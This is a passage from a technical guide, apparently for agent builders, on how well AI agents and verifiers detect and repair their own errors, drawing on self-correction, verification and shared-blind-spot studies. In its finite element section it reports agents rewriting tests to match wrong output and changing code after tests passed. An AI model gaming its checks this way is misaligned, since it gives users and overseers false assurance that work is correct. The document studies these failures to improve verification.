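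Line 9 makes the verifier support each answer and lets it report that it couldn't run a test. Line 10 gives the agent something it can act on. Line 11 prevents rejections over things nobody asked for and leaves the decision to the harness, which accepts the work only if all four answers are PASS. The verifier therefore can't report a failure and still approve the work, as Rajasekaran's early evaluators did. It can still wrongly mark a criterion as PASS.

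## How many of its own errors an agent finds and repairs

A verifier may be more likely to wrongly mark a criterion as PASS when it is the same model that made the error. Agents nearly always check their own work, so builders need to know how many errors those checks catch. The first careful measurements, in 2023, gave discouraging results.

### Early results without outside feedback

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested *intrinsic self-correction*, in which a model reviews and may revise its answer without outside information. GPT-4 solved 95.5% of a sample of school mathematics problems at the first attempt, 91.5% after one round of review and 89.0% after two. On multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round. The researchers had instructed it to find problems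 with its answer, which may have pushed it towards another option. They tried three other wordings on GPT-4 Turbo, and none improved its accuracy.

Earlier experiments had reported gains, but they used the correct answers to decide which answers the model should revise. GPT-3.5 reached 89.7% on the everyday questions with the same help, but it could not tell its right answers from its wrong ones on its own. Once a model knows its first choice on a multiple-choice question was wrong, even a guess improves its odds.

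Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?*, tested GPT-4 on Blocksworld, a puzzle about moving blocks into a required arrangement. GPT-4 solved 40 of 100 puzzles in one attempt. It solved 55 when it also judged its own plans and could try up to 15 times. GPT-4 solved 88 when an ordinary program that checks plans exactly did the judging instead.

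GPT-4 accepted 38 of the 45 invalid final plans, a detection rate of 16%. That figure probably understates how well it detects errors, because the loop stopped as soon as GPT-4 accepted a plan, so most of the final plans were ones it had accepted. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) reports a larger count, in which GPT-4 accepted 64 of 345 invalid Blocksworld plans, a detection rate of 81%.

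The 2024 paper also found the opposite fault, with GPT-4 rejecting correct answers in graph colouring, where a solver assigns colours to points so that no two connected points match. GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings, and its success rate fell from 16% to 2% when it judged its own work. A reliable verdict helped more than detailed feedback. With an exact checker and 15 independent attempts, GPT-4 solved 40% of the problems without receiving any criticism.

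### What has changed since

Newer models do better when they have explicit rules to check. In *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025) raised the Blocksworld score of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro from 49.8% to 89.3% with no outside verifier. Their prompt lists the conditions for each action and tells the model to go through the plan one action at a time, checking those conditions and working out the resulting state. The smaller Gemma 2 model didn't improve on Blocksworld, so the method seems to need a fairly capable model.

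How many errors a model repairs also depends on the type of task. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, asked five models to review their answers to several kinds of problem. In one kind, the model has to choose true or false for each variable so that a logical formula holds. A solution is hard to find but easy to check, and review removed about 66% of the errors on average. It turned a right answer into a wrong one in at most 2.1% of cases. On a set of multiple-choice reasoning questions, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 12.75% of its answers from wrong to right and 13.25% from right to wrong, so its score fell slightly. The experiment didn't compare review with a second independent attempt, so some of the gains may come from trying again.

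The larger change is that agents can now run the code they write. Compilers and tests give them outside information, which Huang and colleagues had already recommended using. But an agent usually has to choose the command or write the test itself. Running a program shows only what it does on one input, so the agent must also pick an input that would reveal the fault and determine what the output should be.

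### Measuring the first check

In September 2026, Luo and colleagues published measurements of how well agents find and repair their own errors. They ran ten models three times each on the 89 tasks of TerminalBench 2.1, a benchmark in which agents work through a command line. The models ranged from the small Qwen3.5-9B to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8. All used the same simple harness, which gave them a terminal and didn't tell them to check their work.

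For each run, the researchers needed to know when the agent first produced a complete candidate, whether that candidate was correct, and what the agent's own check showed.

1. Three language models read the log without seeing the official score. They identified the exact tool call that completed the first candidate, even if the agent later called it a draft.
2. They decided whether the agent then looked for outside evidence that the candidate met a requirement. Running a test counted, and so did confirming that a required file existed, but a statement that the work looked correct did not.
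3. They classified what the evidence showed, using only the checks the agent made before its first repair.
4. The researchers replayed the run up to the candidate and scored it with the official test, as described in the first section.

In one run, the agent had to complete a computer-checkable proof that addition gives the same result in either order. It wrote a full candidate proof and ran the compiler, which reported an error. The candidate also failed the official test when replayed, so this counted as a detected error. The agent corrected one step and compiled the proof again, and the final version passed.

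Replaying the first candidate avoids the problem with the 2023 Blocksworld figure, because the candidate is counted whether or not the agent's check accepted it. Of 2,549 replays, 2,498 gave a valid score. The classification is less certain, since the three judging models were right 77–87% of the time on 20 logs that people had reviewed. The researchers mostly used the majority verdict, which may well be more accurate than any single judge.

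### One hundred first candidates

The agents checked 99.5% of their complete candidates. The checks detected 61.4% of the wrong ones, and the agents repaired 49.4% of the detected errors. Candidates were wrong 92.7% of the time when a check showed an error, but right only 51.5% of the time when it showed none.

These averages hide large differences between models.

| Measure | Average | Range across ten models |
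|---|---|---|
| Candidates the agent checked | 99.5% | 98.1–100% |
| Detection rate | 61.4% | 48.9–71.5% |
| Error signals that were right | 92.7% | 85.5–98.7% |
| Pass reliability | 51.5% | 29.8–67.3% |
| Repair rate | 49.4% | 23.7–75.7% |

Pass reliability is low partly because, on average, 31.9% of first candidates passed the official test. The table below shows the averages as counts per 100 candidates, followed by the results of applying the same checks to a hypothetical agent that gets 80 of 100 right at first.

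| | 32 right at first | 80 right at first |
|---|---|---|
| Right, and the check finds no error | 29 | 72 |
| Right, but the check reports an error (false alarm) | 3 | 8 |
| Wrong, and the check shows an error | 42 | 12 |
| Wrong, but the check finds no error (false pass) | 26 | 8 |
| Pass reliability | 53% | 90% |
| Error signals that are right | 93% | 60% |

(The 53% differs slightly from the published 51.5% because the published figure averages ten separate percentages. The table also ignores the fewer than 1% of checks that gave no usable result.)

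As in the first section's example, a better agent makes a pass more reliable without any change in the verifier. But an error signal becomes much weaker evidence, because eight of every 20 signals are now false alarms, and an agent that acts on them may damage a correct result. This example is a little optimistic, since better agents tend to make errors that are harder to detect. If the detection rate were 50%, the agent would miss ten errors and a pass would be 88% reliable.

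*FeatureArc* (2026) is a benchmark in which coding agents develop software in stages. When a stage ended with the agent's own test passing, the code also passed the benchmark's hidden tests 52.7% of the time, but only 24.5% of the time if the previous stage had failed. The agents rarely noticed their earlier errors, so their tests in later stages often passed even though the code from earlier stages was faulty.

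### What happened after the first check

The agents repaired about 21 of the 42 detected errors in the table. Adding those to the 32 candidates that were right at first gives 53 correct results, but the agents finished with 57.3%. Some of the errors the first check missed must therefore have disappeared later.

The gap is much wider for some models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash went from 40.6% right at first to 77.2% at the end, a gain of 36.5 points. Repairs of errors that its first check exposed account for only about 20 of those points. Six of its 267 runs lack a score for the first candidate, too few to explain the difference. Most of the remaining gain probably came from later checks or further work on the task. The 26 false passes in the table are therefore errors that the first check missed but the agent still had time to find.

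The published detection rate could also overstate how many errors the agents noticed. The judges counted an error as exposed if a command's output contradicted a requirement, even if the agent overlooked the error. The agents may therefore have missed some of the unrepaired errors rather than tried and failed to fix them.

### Stronger agents miss about as many errors

The models differ much more in how often they are right at first than in how many errors get past their checks.

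| Model | Right at first | Detection rate | Missed, per 100 candidates | Repair rate | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 49% | 50% | 26 | 75% | 79% |
| Opus 4.8 | 49% | 58% | 21 | 71% | 78% |
| GLM-5.2 | 45% | 54% | 25 | 76% | 79% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 41% | 49% | 30 | 68% | 77% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 32% | 63% | 25 | 55% | 57% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 21% | 66% | 27 | 33% | 46% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12% | 70% | 27 | 24% | 27% |

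GPT-5.5's first attempt was correct four times as often as Qwen3.5-9B's, but each model missed 26 or 27 errors per 100 candidates. Across all ten models, the number of missed errors per 100 candidates ranged only from 21 to 30. The stronger models made fewer errors but detected a smaller share of them. A likely reason is that weak models often produce code that crashes or won't compile, which almost any check reveals. A larger share of the stronger models' errors are in programs that run normally but give a wrong answer.

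The best way to improve an agent depends on how good it already is. About 73 of every 100 Qwen3.5-9B runs failed, and in about 47 of those 73, the first check had exposed an error that the agent didn't repair. More thorough checks would mostly expose more errors that this agent can't fix. About 21 of every 100 GPT-5.5 runs failed, but in only about six of those 21 had the first check exposed an error that the agent didn't repair. Most of the other GPT-5.5 failures probably began with an error that the first check missed, so GPT-5.5 has more to gain from better checks.

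Luo and colleagues emphasise that a model's repair rate correlates with its final accuracy, at 0.98 across the ten models. Capable models are better at both repairing and writing the first candidate, and each successful repair adds directly to final accuracy, so the correlation doesn't mean that improving repair is always the best use of effort.

### How much of the gain comes from checking

Accuracy rose by 25.4 points on average between the first candidate and the end of the run, and by at least 14.6 points for every model, even though the first check missed 26 errors. This is a strong reason not to set a step budget that ends the run as soon as a complete result exists.

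But the rise doesn't show that a separate verification pass would add 25 points, because the rise includes everything the agent did after the first candidate. Programmers often write a rough version and use the compiler to find its mistakes, and the study counts such a version as a candidate if it attempts the whole task. An agent that couldn't run anything might have taken more care over its first version. Measuring the value of checking would require running the same agents with and without it.

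*Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune, November 2026) comes closer to that comparison. Hamdi and colleagues gave models 17 tasks in finite element analysis, a method engineers use to calculate how a structure behaves by dividing it into many small pieces. In one condition, a model wrote the program in a single response without running anything. In two others, it worked in a harness where it could run and revise code. Each of six models tried every task five times in each condition.

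The models' average success rate was 59% with a single response, 70% in a minimal harness called SimpleAgent, and 63% in OpenHands. Running and revising the code together added 11 points in SimpleAgent and four in OpenHands, much less than the 25-point rise on TerminalBench. The tasks and models differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that the quality of the first candidate is a poor guide to what an agent would deliver without testing.

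The step budget explains part of OpenHands' smaller gain. It allowed each run two million tokens and two hours, and 83 of the 510 OpenHands runs reached one of those limits, compared with nine SimpleAgent runs. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 solved one of the fracture-modelling tasks in all five single responses, but in OpenHands it used up its tokens in all five runs without submitting anything. A harness that saved the latest complete version and tested it at the limit might have recovered some of those results.

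### Why passing checks missed wrong programs

The two harnesses produced 926 submissions, of which 677 were right and 249 wrong. If each submission counts as the agent passing its own work, pass reliability was 73%. Hamdi and colleagues examined all 249 wrong submissions to find out why the agents had accepted them. In every case, the agent had made at least some checks.

Three language models labelled the weaknesses in each run, using definitions that the researchers had developed by reading failed runs. One run can have several weaknesses. The three models chose identical labels in 104 cases and a fourth model decided the other 145, so the exact percentages below are uncertain.

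| Weakness | Runs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tests left out relevant cases | 182 (73%) | GPT-5.6 Sol tested a program for vibrating solids only on a perfect cube, and it failed on a distorted shape |
| Tests checked only general properties | 175 (70%) | GLM-5.2 confirmed that a matrix was symmetric and that rigid movement behaved properly, but the results were still wrong |
| Program and test shared an error | 71 (29%) | Kimi K3 misread a material parameter and used the same reading to calculate the expected results |
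| Agent changed the test to fit the program | 30 (12%) | Kimi K3 replaced a correct expected stress with a calculation that matched its wrong output |
| Agent changed the program after testing | 15 (6%) | GPT-5.6 Luna revised a formula after its tests passed, and the new version gave impossible values |
| Test was too lenient | 11 (4%) | GPT-5.6 Luna allowed an error larger than the movement it was measuring, so an answer of zero would have passed |

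At least one of the first two weaknesses appeared in 220 of the 249 failed runs. This doesn't prove that these weaknesses caused the failures, because the researchers didn't label the 677 successful runs. Agents may rely on narrow or general tests just as often when their programs are right.

More test cases could have revealed many of these errors, but not Kimi K3's misreading of the material parameter, because each new test would have repeated it. Catching that error requires an expected result from an independent source, such as a published example or someone else's solution. The 71 runs with a shared error are evidence that an agent's mistakes can carry over into its checks.

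*FeatureArc* has similar cases. In 239 stages, the agent started from sound code, tested every stated criterion and passed its own tests, but its code still failed the hidden tests. The main fault in 54% of those stages was wrong logic or a misread specification.

An agent that tests its own checking program may still miss errors in it. In *VerifierBench* (2026), agents wrote programs to judge other people's solutions, then tested those programs on examples they had made themselves. One program treated a missing optional setting as empty, although the task gave it a default value. The agent included the setting in every example that the program was supposed to accept, so its tests never exposed the mistake. *VerifierBench* calls this *confirmatory self-testing*. A better example would be a valid solution that differs from the one the agent had in mind.

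Two of the weaknesses are easier for a harness to prevent. Fourteen of the 15 untested changes happened in SimpleAgent, which accepted a submission if the agent's latest command had run without an error, even if the agent hadn't tested the submitted version of the program. A harness can store a fingerprint of the tested files and refuse a submission that doesn't match. It can also keep the original tests and show a reviewer every later change to an expected result. It shouldn't block all such changes, because an agent sometimes has a good reason to correct a test.

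### Skill at coding and skill at testing

An agent's success rate on its tasks poorly predicts how well it will check them. Hamdi and colleagues also asked 15 models to write tests for the same programming tasks, and counted a test as successful only if it accepted a correct program and rejected every faulty one provided. Claude Fable 5.1 had the best programming score, 87.1%, but only 49.9% of its tests succeeded. GPT-5.6 Luna wrote correct programs 54.1% of the time, and 74.3% of its tests succeeded. GPT-6 Astra had the highest test success rate, 82.6%.

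The researchers then divided the work between two models. GPT-6 Astra wrote the programs, and Claude Fable 5.1 wrote tests from the task description without seeing the source code. The tester could run each program, report failures and decide when to submit. This pair succeeded in 79 of 85 runs, and in 75 with the roles reversed.

In one of those runs, Fable's first program for calculating how a rubber-like material stretches matched a known solution to about ten decimal places, but that check was too narrow to reveal two wrong formulas. Astra tried other loads and shapes, and the program failed seven of the first 15 tests. Fable corrected one formula, which left four failures. Astra then moved every point on the boundary by the same amount, which should have shifted the interior equally but didn't. Fable used that result to find the second wrong formula. The third version passed all 27 of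 Astra's tests and the official evaluation.

It is hard to tell how much the separate tester contributed overall, because the pairs could run and revise their programs, while a model working alone wrote a single response and couldn't run anything. Working alone, Astra succeeded in 82.4% of attempts and Fable in 87.1%. The pairs scored 92.9% and 88.2%. A fair comparison would let each model test its own work with the same budget. The testers also approved all 16 wrong programs that the two pairs submitted.

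### Training an agent to check its own work

An agent can learn to check and repair its work better by imitating a stronger agent. The usual method, *full-trajectory distillation*, trains a weaker model (the student) on logs of a stronger model (the teacher) completing tasks. But in those logs, the teacher checks its own candidate solutions. When the student works alone, it has to check and repair the solutions it produces, which may contain quite different errors.

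Luo and colleagues therefore developed *student-conditioned verification distillation*, or SCVD.

1. The student works on a task until it has a complete candidate, which may be right or wrong.
2. The teacher takes over with the same history and the same files. A temporary instruction tells it to test the candidate against the original request, repair any defect and test again.
3. The researchers keep the run only if the final result passes the official test.
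4. They remove the temporary instruction and train the student to imitate the teacher's part. The student's own part stays in the log as context, but the student doesn't learn to repeat it.

They trained three Qwen3.5 models this way, with GLM-5.2 as the teacher and about 7,500 examples each. For comparison, they trained the same models by full-trajectory distillation on the same tasks. They also tested the trained models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks unlike those used in training.

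| Student | Method | TerminalBench 2.1 | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | no training | 26.6% | 62.0% |
| | full trajectory | 27.7% | 36.1% |
| | SCVD | 36.3% | 59.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | no training | 46.4% | 70.5% |
| | full trajectory | 55.1% | 64.1% |
| | SCVD | 63.3% | 72.7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | no training | 38.2% | 65.7% |
| | full trajectory | 45.3% | 53.5% |
| | SCVD | 49.8% | 70.0% |

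SCVD raised TerminalBench scores by 9.7, 16.9 and 11.6 points and avoided the large losses that full-trajectory distillation caused on software repair tasks. On tasks that all three versions of a model could solve, SCVD reduced the number of turns by 12–36%. The models wrote 2.6 to 4.1 times as much text, but total token use fell by 0.3–22% because they took fewer turns and so reread the history less often.

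Part of the improvement came from better first candidates. On average, the students' first candidates were right 5.5 points more often, although the training covered only what the teacher did after its own first candidate. The net gain after the first candidate grew by 7.2 points, but this figure combines finding errors with fixing them, so it doesn't show which of the two improved. Fewer than 2% of the SCVD runs turned a right candidate into a wrong final result.

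A smaller experiment tested whether it matters which model writes the candidate. Qwen3.5-9B scored 33.3% after training on continuations of its own candidates, 29.2% with the teacher's candidates, and 31.5% and 31.8% with candidates from two other Qwen models. The order fits the theory, but each score is an average of three runs with a standard deviation of up to five points, so the evidence for the theory is weaker than the evidence that the method works.

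SCVD needs tasks with reliable official tests and a teacher model that is better than the student. It can bring a small model closer to its teacher but offers no obvious way to improve the strongest model available.

The temporary instruction may be useful even without training. Under it, the teacher must not take the expected result from the program it is checking or rely on evidence from before the last change. Those rules address two of the weaknesses in the finite element runs, the shared error and the untested revision. The experiment didn't include an untrained student with this instruction in its prompt, but a builder could easily test that first.

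## When the verifier misses the same errors as the agent

Of the agent's 249 wrong engineering programs in the previous section, 71 contained the same error as their tests. A *shared blind spot* is a kind of error that an agent tends to make and its verifier tends to miss. A verifier can be good at detecting errors in general but poor at detecting this agent's errors, which are the only ones it has to find.

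### Where a shared blind spot comes from

An agent and its verifier may run on the same model. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied six models that answer questions about medical images. For each of 1,503 wrong answers, they had the same model answer the question again in a fresh session, without seeing its first answer. It gave the right answer in 125 cases (8%). In 1,138 cases (76%), it repeated the original error or gave an answer compatible with it.

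A model can also miss an error when it checks its work in the same conversation. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) gives the example of a model whose own reply stated that 1 + 1 is 3 and who ended its turn without correcting this. The model corrected the same statement at once when it appeared in the user's message. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) cites this effect as a reason to review work in a new session, though it didn't measure the effect directly.

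Two unrelated models can share a misreading of the task. Suppose a user asks to delete accounts that nobody has used for 90 days, and a managing agent passes this on as "delete accounts older than 90 days". A second agent deletes them. A verifier that receives only the manager's version confirms that every old account is gone and accepts the work. Both models received the same wrong instruction, so replacing either one might not fix the error.

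Tests can repeat the misreading of the model that wrote them, even though they contain no model themselves. The second agent might write a test that creates a 100-day-old account, marks it as used yesterday and expects the program to delete it. The wrong program would pass this test and a correct one would fail. Kimi K3's tests failed to catch its misread material parameter in this way.

A verifier that shares nothing with the agent can also miss errors. It may accept most work, whoever produced it. This may be partly because checking is hard, since *Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* reports that models are often less accurate at verifying answers than at solving the same tasks. Other errors are hard for anyone to see, such as the tiny numerical error in the mathematics problem described earlier.

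All six causes leave the same record, a wrong candidate marked "accept", so a low detection rate alone does not show that the verifier shares the agent's blind spots.

### What a model gains by checking its own answers

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, compared 37 open models from seven families on nine benchmarks, including mathematics, logic puzzles and factual questions. One model, the *solver*, answered each question. Another, or the same one, read the question and the answer, reasoned about them and judged the answer correct or incorrect. The researchers measured the benefit as

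verifier gain = accuracy of the accepted answers − accuracy of the solver.

The first term is the pass reliability from earlier sections. In the previous section's table of 100 first candidates, the gain from the same checks was 21 points for the weaker agent and 10 for the stronger one. A verifier that accepts everything has a gain of zero.

Verifier gain is the predicted improvement in accuracy when a solver retries from scratch until the verifier accepts an answer. Lu and colleagues tested the prediction on 144 pairs of models, and it became more accurate as they raised the number of attempts from three to ten. But the measure doesn't account for the extra attempts needed when the verifier rejects correct answers. Suppose half of a solver's answers are right, and the verifier accepts a tenth of those and none of the wrong ones. The gain is 50 points, the highest possible, but each accepted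 answer takes 20 attempts on average.

The results depended on who wrote the answers. The paper charts the gains without giving averages, but their order is clear.

| Answers the model checks | Verifier gain | Wrong answers accepted by models that solve better |
|---|---|---|
| Its own | smallest | more |
| From other models in its family | slightly larger | more |
| From other families | largest | slightly fewer |

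The reasoning models in the study, from the Qwen3 and DeepSeek families, gained almost nothing from checking their own answers. Reasoning training made Qwen3 much better at solving problems and at checking answers from other model families, but it also made Qwen3 more likely to accept its own wrong answers.

Lu and colleagues then measured how similar the solver's and verifier's written solutions were. They converted each solution into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and compared the lists. The more similar the two models' solutions were, the more wrong answers the verifier accepted. The gain from verification fell as similarity rose when the models came from different families, but gains within a family were too small to show a strong trend.

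A shared blind spot could explain this, but reasoning models may also gain little from a second check by the same model because they already checked their answers while solving and corrected the errors they could find. Lu and colleagues searched the solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and "wait", and found them in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of outputs from the older Llama3 and Qwen2.5 models.

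The comparison also changes both the author of the answers and the answers themselves. When a Qwen3 model checks other families' answers instead of its own, many come from weaker solvers, whose errors may be easier for any verifier to detect. To separate these effects, an experiment has to give the same wrong answers to several verifiers.

### Its own errors and other models' errors

In the medical-image study, Jin and colleagues first had each of six models check its own answers in a fresh session, using questions from five datasets. The models accepted 71.0% of the wrong answers. Medical images seem unusually difficult to check. In a smaller comparison, models accepted wrong answers 22–34 percentage points more often on medical images than on general ones. A tendency to accept most answers, right or wrong, could by itself explain the 71% rate.

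The researchers therefore collected 20,394 wrong answers from all six models and had every model judge each one, which gave 122,364 verdicts. Because all the answers were wrong, any verdict that accepted one was a false pass. The verifiers worked in fresh sessions and weren't told which model had produced an answer.

An invented example with two models, A and B, shows why the full matrix is needed. Each figure is the share of wrong answers that a verifier accepts.

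| Verifier | Author of the wrong answers | Without sharing | With sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 90% | 96% |
| A | B | 75% | 75% |
| B | A | 75% | 75% |
| B | B | 50% | 75% |

Two differences between the models explain all four figures in the "without sharing" column, so the figures aren't evidence of a shared blind spot. A's errors are easier to accept, because A accepts 90% of its own errors and 75% of B's, and B also accepts more of A's errors than of its own. A is also the laxer verifier, because it accepts more of each model's errors than B does.

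The calculation uses *odds*, the number accepted divided by the number rejected. An acceptance rate of 90% means odds of 9, and 75% means odds of 3. In the "with sharing" column, the odds triple whenever a model judges its own error, from 9 to 27 for A and from 1 to 3 for B. Model B now accepts 75% of both models' errors, so its blind spot for its own errors is visible only when its verdicts are compared with A's.

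Jin and colleagues' statistical model makes this adjustment for six verifiers at once. It estimates how lax each verifier is and how easy each model's errors are to accept, then calculates how much the odds of accepting an error rise when the verifier and author are the same model. An odds ratio of 1 would mean no increase.

| Verifier | Odds ratio for its own errors | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
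| Lingshu-7B | 2.32 | 2.06–2.62 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 2.37 | 2.11–2.67 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 3.17 | 2.81–3.58 |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 4.36 | 3.63–5.25 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 5.38 | 4.68–6.19 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 8.53 | 7.37–9.87 |

All six models were more likely to accept their own errors, even after the adjustment for laxness. If a verifier would otherwise accept a particular wrong answer 60% of the time, an odds ratio of 2.32 raises that to 78%, and one of 8.53 raises it to 93%.

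The models may prefer their own answers, right or wrong. To test this, Jin and colleagues had all six verifiers judge 1,200 new answers, half of them right. The paper's adjusted figures show an average extra acceptance of about 17.6 points for a model's own wrong answers and 10.5 points for its own right ones. The difference of 7.1 points (95% interval 2.2 to 12.0) suggests that the effect is stronger for errors, but for two of the six models the difference went the other way. The evidence that models favour their own answers is stronger than the evidence that they are specifically blind to their own errors. The researchers say their data can't establish whether the cause is a shared blind spot, the style of the answers or something else.

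Hiding the proposed answer from the model didn't stop it from missing its own errors. One method had the model answer the question again from scratch and accepted the original answer if the two matched. This accepted 83–95% of wrong answers, depending on the dataset, because the model so often repeated its mistake. That was more than when the model was asked directly whether the answer was correct.

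Asking a narrower question worked better. In the researchers' method, MirageCheck, the model answers afresh, then writes a question that would decide between the original answer and the new one, such as which lung contains a shadow. A new session answers that question from the image without seeing either answer, and a final step determines which answer the observation supports. MirageCheck accepted 39.5% of wrong answers, compared with 58.9% for the best alternative method. A model can therefore catch some of its own errors if it has to look for a specific fact. The check was still weak. Its acceptance rate for right answers and rejection rate for wrong ones averaged 61.2%, while accepting every answer would score 50%.

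### Missing knowledge or missing activation

A model that accepts its own error may lack the knowledge to recognise it, or may have the knowledge and fail to use it. Tsui designed *Self-Correction Bench* to separate these explanations by testing each error in two positions. In one version, the error is part of the model's own reply, which the model then continues. In the other, the identical text is in the user's message. If the model corrects the error only in the user's message, it has the necessary knowledge.

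Tsui defines the *self-correction blind spot* as

1 − (accuracy after an error in the model's own reply ÷ accuracy after the same error in the user's message).

The blind spot measures how much less often a model reaches the right answer when an error is its own instead of the user's. If a model succeeds 80% of the time with the user's errors and 28% of the time with its own, its blind spot is 65%, the relative drop between the two rates. The average across 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%, meaning they failed to correct almost two thirds of the errors in their own replies that they could have corrected in a user's message.

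Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, which would bring the average down to about 7%. Since "Wait" adds no information about the problem, in most of these failures the model must have had the knowledge it needed but not used it.

The cause seems to be that models see too few examples of self-correction in training. The typical response in five common training sets contained no correcting words such as "wait" or "however". In two large sets written by reasoning models, the median response contained 30 such words in one set and 170 in the other. When Tsui trained a small Llama model on 5,306 examples from one of those two sets, its blind spot shrank by 76.0%.

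Reasoning models had a small blind spot or none, and some corrected their own errors slightly more often than a user's. Qwen3-32B, which can run with reasoning on or off, reached the right answer after an error in its own reply 4.5% of the time with reasoning off, 79.3% with "Wait" added and 89.4% with reasoning on. Many current agents run on reasoning models, so their rate of this failure is probably lower than 64.5%.

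The errors Tsui inserted may also be easier to correct than the ones models actually make. In a separate test, Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's. The models corrected only 4.3–10.8% of them. The rest may have required knowledge the models lacked or been too subtle to notice. However, the models might find more in a verification pass, which, unlike this test, tells them to look for errors.

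Together with Lu and colleagues' results, this suggests that changing the conversation helps most with models that don't correct themselves as they work. A reasoning model has already removed many of the errors it can recognise. The remaining errors are more likely to come from its weights or from a misreading of the task, and would persist in a fresh session.

### Errors that different models share

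Models from different developers also make some of the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards to measure how often two models chose the same wrong option when both got a question wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected if wrong options are picked at random |
|---|---|---|---|
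| HELM | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |

When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer more often if they came from the same company or had the same architecture. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they had neither in common. Models from different companies can still make the same errors. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection.

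The random baseline is too low because some wrong options are more tempting than others, so unrelated models would tend to choose them too. Some answer keys also contain errors. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT and Claude models shared some confident wrong answers on difficult science questions, but in one case every model chose D and the answer key listed B. The paper includes faulty questions among the possible explanations.

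Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how such similarity affects a model's verdicts. Their similarity measure subtracts the agreement expected from the two models' accuracies alone, so two independent models score zero however accurate they are. Nine models judged other models' answers without an answer key, and all nine gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. For instance, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of the small Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). The researchers also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes.

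Later studies found the same pattern on other kinds of task. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine models were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with about 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. In programming, *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) found 104 non-existent software package names that all five frontier models it tested had invented. A verifier that relies on its memory might well accept such a name, but checking the package registry would expose the error.

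Multiple-choice tests may understate how often all models fail on the same question. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) examined 67 models and found almost no multiple-choice questions that all of them got wrong. When the same difficult science questions required a written answer, no model answered some of them correctly. One likely reason is that when 67 models choose from a few options, at least one will often guess right.

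A lower correlation doesn't necessarily prevent many shared errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had pairs of models judge the same true and false claims. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors, then

share of false claims that both accept = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)].

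Suppose the agent and the verifier each accept 20% of false claims. If their errors were independent, 4% of false claims would get past both. With a correlation of 0.36 between their errors, 9.8% do. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers this to 8.2%, while keeping the correlation at 0.36 and reducing each model's error rate to 15% lowers it to 6.8%.

The correlations in this example are the averages that Gorbett and colleagues measured within and across families, using small classifiers that read each model's internal activity. Pairs of models from the same family both accepted 9.8% of false claims, compared with 8.9% for pairs from different families. With a second type of classifier, the share was slightly higher across families (8.9% against 8.4%). Lu and colleagues found large cross-family gains, but their tasks were different. Gorbett and colleagues' models judged fixed claims that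 none of them had written, so a model's preference for its own answers couldn't affect the results. A builder choosing another verifier has to consider its accuracy as well as its family.

### Testing for a shared blind spot

A builder can run a small version of the medical-image experiment. It needs two agents based on different models, a set of tasks with an independent test, and wrong candidates that the agents produced themselves. Planted errors are a poor substitute because they may be much easier to notice. Each model then judges every wrong candidate in a fresh session, with the same instructions and tools, without knowing which model produced it.

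In an invented result with 100 wrong candidates from each agent, model A accepts 60 of its own and 40 of B's, while model B accepts 30 of A's and 35 of its own. The odds are 1.50 and 0.67 for A, and 0.43 and 0.54 for B. Multiplying the two odds for a model's own errors and dividing by the other two gives

(1.50 × 0.54) / (0.67 × 0.43) ≈ 2.8.

If the models were no more likely to accept their own errors than each other's, the result would be 1. The figure of 2.8 combines the effects for both models, so if the two effects are equal, each model has an odds ratio of about 1.7. The 95% interval for the combined figure is roughly 1.2 to 6.4. With only 20 or 30 wrong candidates from each agent, a blind spot of this size would be hard to distinguish from chance. The builder would also need to include correct candidates to find out whether the models simply favour their own work.

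Further comparisons can narrow down the cause. Each changes one thing and leaves the rest of the check as it was.

| Change | Likely cause if the verifier now rejects more wrong candidates |
|---|---|
| Move the check from the agent's conversation to a fresh session | the shared conversation |
| Replace the agent's summary of the task with the user's own words | a misreading in the summary |
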